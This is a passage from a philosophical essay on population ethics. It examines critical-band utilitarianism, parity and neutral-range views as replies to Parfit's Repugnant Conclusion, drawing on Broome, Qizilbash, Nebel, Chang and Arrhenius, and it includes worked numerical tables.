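Broome regards his remaining objection as the most serious. In the move from A to C, Eve's well-being falls from 4 to 3, which is bad, and Cain comes into existence at level 3, which is supposed to be neutral. A bad change and a neutral change should together be bad, so C should be worse than A. But if levels 1 and 3 are both in the neutral range, C cannot be worse. C is better than B, since Cain gains 2 while Eve loses only 1, and they end up equal. If A were at least as good as C, A would therefore be better than B, but A and B are on a par. C cannot be better than A either. A is better than D, so C would then be better than D, but C and D are on a par.

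A and C are therefore incommensurate, and adding Cain has cancelled Eve's loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". It can also cancel gains. If Eve rises from 1 to 2 and Cain is added at level 1, the move from (3, 1, Ω) to (3, 2, 1) is not an improvement. Parfit's solution to the paradox depends on greediness, since that solution implies that b is not worse than a even though the first two people lose 2 units each.

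Greediness is harder to accept on a large scale. Suppose Adam and Eve are at levels 30 and 40 in one world, while in another they and a hundred additional people are all at 3. If 1 and 3 are in the neutral range, critical-band utilitarianism does not rank these worlds either. Broome is thinking of global warming, which will harm a great many people but may also add many who would otherwise not have existed. He finds it incredible that the added people could stop global warming from being bad.

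Broome's own theory gives no firmer verdict. Subtracting the value of A from the value of C gives

(9 − 3ν) − (7 − 2ν) = 2 − ν.

So C is better than A if ν is below 2 and worse if ν is above 2. If ν may lie on either side of 2, it is indeterminate whether C is worse. In the large example, the two-person world scores 68 and the 102-person world scores 204 if ν is 1, but they score 64 and 0 if ν is 3. Rabinowicz asks whether it is any more credible that the badness of global warming is indeterminate. In *The Parity View and Intuitions of Neutrality*, Qizilbash likewise argues that parity may fit Broome's intuitions at least as well as vagueness does.

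Broome accepts that vagueness is just as greedy. He replies that he offers vagueness as a replacement for neutrality, not as an interpretation of it, so he is not claiming that adding Cain is neutral. This makes his position consistent, but it does not make his verdict on global warming easier to believe. He also concedes that it makes little practical difference which of the two theories we accept, since knowing how to choose is just as hard on either.

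Rabinowicz denies that the neutral range was supposed to exclude greediness. If adding Cain did not change the value of the world, Eve's loss would make C worse than A. But A and B are not equally good, so adding Cain does change the value of the world, even though it makes the world neither better nor worse. Qizilbash agrees that the core of the intuition is only that there is a neutral range. In a 2012 book on climate change, Broome builds the ban on greediness into the intuition and argues that refuting part of it refutes the whole. Qizilbash replies that those who hold parity views never defended the ban.

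Qizilbash had earlier suggested, as a hunch, that an addition on a par with the status quo cannot justify a significant sacrifice of other values. This would make the world with 102 people at level 3 worse than the original. But then it could not be better than a world in which Adam and Eve stay at 30 and 40 and the other hundred live at level 1. If it were, the original would be better than that world too, and a mere addition within the neutral range would have made things worse. So anyone who accepts the hunch must deny that raising a hundred people from 1 to 3 outweighs what Adam and Eve lose. Rabinowicz himself says it is open to doubt whether the gains outweigh the losses, since each of the hundred gains much less than Adam or Eve loses.

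By 2018 Qizilbash was unsure whether the parity view should extend beyond mere addition. But restricting it to mere addition would not remove the greediness, because the argument about A and C relies only on mere additions, comparisons between worlds with the same people, and transitivity, all of which he accepts.

Nebel thinks that greediness leads back to the fudge objection. If adding Cain can offset Eve's loss, his existence must have some value that counts against that loss, and defenders of parity have to say what that value is. Elliott Thornley points out that, on views with a neutral range, even lives with nothing good or bad in them can neutralise goodness or badness elsewhere. Suppose that Cain spends his whole life in a coma, at level 0, while Eve rises from 4 to 5. The difference between (3, 5, 0) and A is 1 − ν, so if the neutral range runs from 0 to 5, the new world is not better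 than A. Yet it is hard to see what in Cain's life could offset Eve's gain.

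## From excellent lives to lives barely worth living: how much is blocked

If a+ is on a par with a, mere addition and levelling no longer prove that b is better than a, but b could still be better. Similarly, a poet may be on a par with a novelist even though some greater poet is better than that novelist.

As Parfit recognised, a cannot be better than b, since a would then also be better than a+. For the same reason, a and b cannot be equally good. So either b is better than a or they are incommensurate.

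In critical-band utilitarianism, the answer depends on how high the band reaches. Subtracting a's sum from b's gives

(32 − 4c) − (20 − 2c) = 12 − 2c,

which is positive at every level below 6. If the band runs from 0 to 5, b is therefore better than a, even though a+ is on a par with a. Anyone who wants to keep Parfit's judgement that b is not better than a needs a band that extends above 6. Adding someone at level 6 to a world of people at level 10 would then be neutral.

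Even with the lower band, Parfit's repeated steps do not get far. Each sum is linear in c, so we only need to check the two ends of the band.

| World | Value | If c = 0 | If c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: 2 people at 10 | 20 − 2c | 20 | 10 |
| b: 4 people at 8 | 32 − 4c | 32 | 12 |
| 8 people at 6 | 48 − 8c | 48 | 8 |
| 16 people at 4 | 64 − 16c | 64 | −16 |
| 32 people at 3 | 96 − 32c | 96 | −64 |

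World b is ahead of a at both ends, so it is better than a. The third world is ahead at one end and behind at the other, so it is not better than a, and neither are the later worlds. The series therefore stops producing worlds better than a one step later than Parfit wanted. This is a small concession, since a world of four people at level 8 is hardly repugnant.

### The weak repugnant conclusion

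In Nebel's single-round version of the paradox, A has one group of ten billion people at level 100, A+ adds 99 groups of the same size at level 1, and Z has all 100 groups at level 2. A fourth world, E, adds to A a single group at level −1, whose members have lives not worth living. The values below are per group.

| World | Value | If c = 0 | If c = 3 | If c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 − c | 100 | 97 | 95 |
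| A+ | 199 − 100c | 199 | −101 | −301 |
| Z | 200 − 100c | 200 | −100 | −300 |
| E | 99 − 2c | 99 | 93 | 89 |

With a band from 0 to 5, neither A nor Z is better than the other, because A is far ahead at c = 5 and Z is ahead at c = 0. Nebel calls this the weak repugnant conclusion: however many excellent lives a world contains, a large enough population of mediocre lives is not worse. The conclusion still holds if the lives in Z are even worse, because at c = 0 the sum is total well-being, and enough lives at level 0.01 have a greater total than A.

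Whatever the formula, A cannot be better than Z if Z is better than A+ and A+ is not worse than A, just as a cannot be better than b. Yet many opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion believe that A is better than Z.

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, offer a way to make this result less troubling. They use the idea of permissible preferences to distinguish degrees to which one thing comes close to being better than another. Suppose that each critical level from 0 to 5 gives a permissible ordering. In Nebel's case, Z ranks higher than A only at critical levels below about 1.01. If the lives in Z are at level 0.01, Z ranks higher only at critical levels below 0.01, however large its population. So the poorer the lives in Z, the closer A comes to being better than Z, though it is never actually better.

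### Raising the bottom of the band

A defender of the theory could raise the bottom of the band to 3. A would then be better than Z at every level in the band. But A would also be better than A+, so mere addition would make the world worse, and the reply to the paradox would no longer use parity.

The higher bottom also leads to what Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with lives worth living. E is better than A+ at every level from 3 to 5. Adding just three groups at level 1 would be worse than adding the one group at −1. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) thinks the name is unfair, because people who accept such a view would still regret the existence of the people with bad lives. But he cannot see how the view could be true.

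The band can avoid the sadistic conclusion by extending down to 0, the level of a neutral life. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga define a neutral life as one that is neither better nor worse for the person living it than a life with no experiences. But if the band runs from 0 to 5, E and A+ are unranked, even though E is worse than A and A+ is not. Nebel calls this the weak sadistic conclusion, which says that adding people with bad lives is not always worse than adding people with good ones.

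Qizilbash places the lower border of the neutral range around where lives start to be worth living, so his view leads to the two weak conclusions. Making the border vague does not remove them. If it is indeterminate whether the range begins at 0 or at 3, A is not determinately better than Z, and it is not determinately false that adding the bad lives is better.

Critical-band utilitarianism does avoid a different problem, which Parfit calls the callous conclusion. He points out that if all lives between level 0 and the critical level have no value, it does not matter whether the people we add are barely or reasonably well off. Under critical-band utilitarianism, adding someone at level 4 is better than adding someone at level 1, because the sum is greater for every c.

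### Populations just above the range

The top of the band limits how poor the lives in a better, larger population can be. With a band from 0 to 5, 96 groups at level 6 are better than A, and so are 951 groups at level 5.1. For any population of excellent lives, some much larger population with lives just above the top of the band is better. Parfit makes the same point about critical-level views, and considers this conclusion much less repugnant if lives at that level are reasonably good, as Broome supposes.

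Qizilbash can agree, since on his view lives above the neutral range are flourishing. But this reply works only if the range is wide. Suppose it runs only from 0 to 1.5. A+ is still on a par with A, and Z, with its 100 groups at level 2, is still not better than A. However, 200 groups at level 2 are better than A. The theory then blocks Nebel's argument but still implies the Repugnant Conclusion if lives at level 2 count as barely worth living.

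This makes Broome's objection about width more serious. If the mark of parity keeps the range's width insignificant, lives just above the range are not significantly better than lives barely worth living. The mark also leads more directly to the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose A+ adds to A a million groups at level 1, and Z has everyone at level 2. In the move from A+ to Z, one group loses 98 units per person and everyone in the other million groups gains 1 unit. If that is a significant improvement, and A+ is on a par with A, the mark implies that Z is better than A.

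To resist this, Qizilbash has to deny that the improvement is significant for the world, deny that such a large addition results in parity, or weaken the mark. The first denial is hard to believe when so many people gain, and the second would mean giving up his answer to Nebel's case. Weakening the mark avoids the problem, but he would then have to give up the idea that parity is rough equality.

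Removing the upper limit would rule out the Repugnant Conclusion completely, since a larger population would never be better than a smaller one. But then even doubling everyone's well-being while adding one superb life would not make the world better.

The Spring 2009 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Repugnant Conclusion describes a similar difficulty for views with a single critical level. The level must be high enough to avoid versions of the Repugnant Conclusion, but low enough to allow the addition of clearly good lives. A band meets the first requirement with its top, which keeps Z from being better than A, and the second with its bottom, which keeps added good lives from making the world worse.

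That edition does not include parity among its eight kinds of response. It assumes "full comparability among populations" when it derives the conclusion from mere addition, and it sets possible incomparability aside in a parenthesis. One of the eight responses is to question how we compare and measure welfare, but it concerns goods that no amount of lesser goods can outweigh. The entry's bibliography does not list Qizilbash, and most of the works in it date from 2004 or earlier.

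### Chang's series

In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang uses parity to answer an argument that involves no mere addition. The argument starts with a world of many excellent lives. In each later world, everyone is slightly worse off but there are many more people. If each world were better than the one before, the last world, a vast population with lives barely worth living, would be better than the first. Chang replies that the series contains at least one zone where each world is on a par with its predecessor, not better than it. Because parity is not transitive, the first world can still be better than the last.

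She argues for parity by eliminating the alternatives. Let Q be a world in the zone and P its predecessor. To show that P and Q are comparable, she imagines a third world, P+, with P's quality of life and Q's larger population. P+ is better than P, and it differs from Q only slightly, in quality of life. As in her chaining argument, such a small difference cannot turn comparability into incomparability, so Q is comparable with P too. Someone who thinks that populations of different sizes are incomparable would deny that P+ is better than P, because they also differ in size.

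Chang also rejects the idea that it is merely indeterminate whether Q is better than P. If it is indeterminate whether a man is bald, we can settle it by stipulation. But flipping a coin to decide whether Q is better leaves open which world is better. This argument counts against vagueness only inside the zone. Chang allows vagueness at the borders, where Qizilbash also puts it.

Chang's main positive argument is that parity preserves the thought that makes the series persuasive, namely that a large gain in quantity can compensate for a small loss in quality. Suppose 1,000 people live at quality 100. The world would be worse if they lived at 99 instead. Increasing their number to 1,500 could compensate by making the new world on a par with the original, but not better. Whether this is enough depends on what "compensate" means. It will not satisfy someone who thinks that a large enough population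 always makes the new world better. Chang replies that even doubling the number of poor lives may not be an improvement if those lives also become slightly worse.

Critical-band utilitarianism also interrupts the series of improvements. With a band from 0 to 5, enough extra people can outweigh any small loss while everyone stays above level 5. Once lives fall to level 5 or below, no number of extra people makes the next world better, because with the critical level c set at 5, they add no value or reduce it. No later step is an improvement either, whereas Chang allows several zones without improvements, with improvements between them.

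But breaking the series does not answer the argument from mere addition. If A+ is not worse than A and Z is better than A+, then A cannot be better than Z, even if the series from A to Z is broken. Someone who accepts Chang's solution and wants to say that A is better than Z must still reject one of those two judgements.

Chang also says that what Qizilbash calls parity is what most people would call incomparability. She identifies his mark of parity with the small-improvement argument, which philosophers first used to establish incomparability. Her reading leaves out the other half of the mark, that any significant improvement to one of the two items makes it better than the other.

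She has a better objection to the idea that two things are incomparable only if no improvement in one could make it better than the other. Someone may think that a mediocre musician and a mediocre physicist are incomparable in creativity, yet accept that the physicist would be more creative after improving enough to become another Einstein. This example counts against the weaker mark that Qizilbash considers, but not against his original one, on which incomparable things need only remain unranked after some significant changes.

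Nebel has a separate reason for thinking that a mere addition leaves two worlds comparable. With a band from 0 to 5, (100, 100) is better than both (100, 1) and (100, Ω). So if comparability is transitive, (100, 1) and (100, Ω) are comparable, even though neither is at least as good as the other. But Nebel acknowledges that philosophers do not usually assume that comparability is transitive.

### Parfit's later view

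By 2016, Parfit wanted to defend the claim that A is better than Z. He proposed that enough high-quality lives are better than any number of lives that are much less good, even though every life worth living adds value and this value never diminishes. This view seems to require a sharp point in the series where a tiny loss of quality outweighs any gain in numbers. Parfit avoids this by making the comparisons imprecise.

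He imagines people who stop developing at different ages. The best adult lives may not be better than some number of the best lives of people who stop developing at 12, those lives may not be better than some number of the best lives of people who stop at 11, and so on. The best adult lives can still be better than any number of lives with only a baby's pleasures, because "not better than" is not transitive when comparisons are imprecise.

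Chang doubts that imprecision helps if it is a form of equality. If a world is only imprecisely equal to its predecessor, a large enough improvement should make it better, and the chain of improvements could start again. Qizilbash's rough equality faces the same objection, but he can reply that once lives fall within the neutral range, adding more of them doesn't make the world better.

Parfit also considers an argument in which the original people gain. A has N people at level 100. Alpha raises those N people to level 200 and adds a million times as many people at level 1. Y has the same people as Alpha, all at level 2. Parfit accepts that Alpha is better than A but denies that Y is better than Alpha, because Y has no art, science, deep love or friendship. He distinguishes this concern for the quality of lives from elitism.

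A third argument uses two smaller changes. The first raises the N people from 100 to 101 and adds a million times as many people at 95. The second puts everyone at 99. Parfit accepts that the first change is an improvement, so he has to say that the second leaves the world only imprecisely as good. He admits that this is implausible in itself, since the best lives fall by only 2 units. But he finds the Repugnant Conclusion even less plausible, and he thinks an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is easier than accepting its conclusion.

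Arrhenius describes how Parfit came to this position in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*. In an earlier lecture, Parfit said that a difference in the number of people itself makes worlds less precisely comparable, which is close to Qizilbash's view. After criticism from Arrhenius, Parfit instead attributed the imprecision to conflicts between values such as equality and the quality of the best lives. Arrhenius considers this a much more likely source of imprecision, and it can also affect comparisons between worlds with the same people.

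Even so, he doubts that Parfit's last example contains such a conflict. When everyone moves to level 99, the best things in life become slightly worse for a few people, but they may become better for a million times as many. Or the best things may stay the same for everyone, and only the suffering may be shared more equally.

He also breaks the levelling into smaller steps. In each step, one of the best-off people loses slightly, and each person in a group of the worst-off gains at least as much. If each step is an improvement when the group is large enough, the whole change is an improvement. Parfit therefore has to reject at least one of these steps, although nobody loses much and the group that gains can be as large as we like.

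A further objection is that a life in Z could include sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of suffering so terrible that the life as a whole is barely worth living. Such a life contains the best things, so their loss cannot explain why a world of these mixed lives is not better than A. Another world could contain the same number of drab lives, each slightly better overall than the mixed ones. Arrhenius thinks this drab world is clearly better than the mixed world. So if the mixed world is better than A, the drab world is too.

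Qizilbash avoids these objections because he accepts that levelling makes the world better. But a wide neutral range commits him to rejecting the step from A to Alpha. With a range from 0 to 5, Alpha scores higher than A if c = 0 and far lower if c = 5, so it is not better than A, even though the original people are twice as well off in Alpha and everyone else there has a life worth living.
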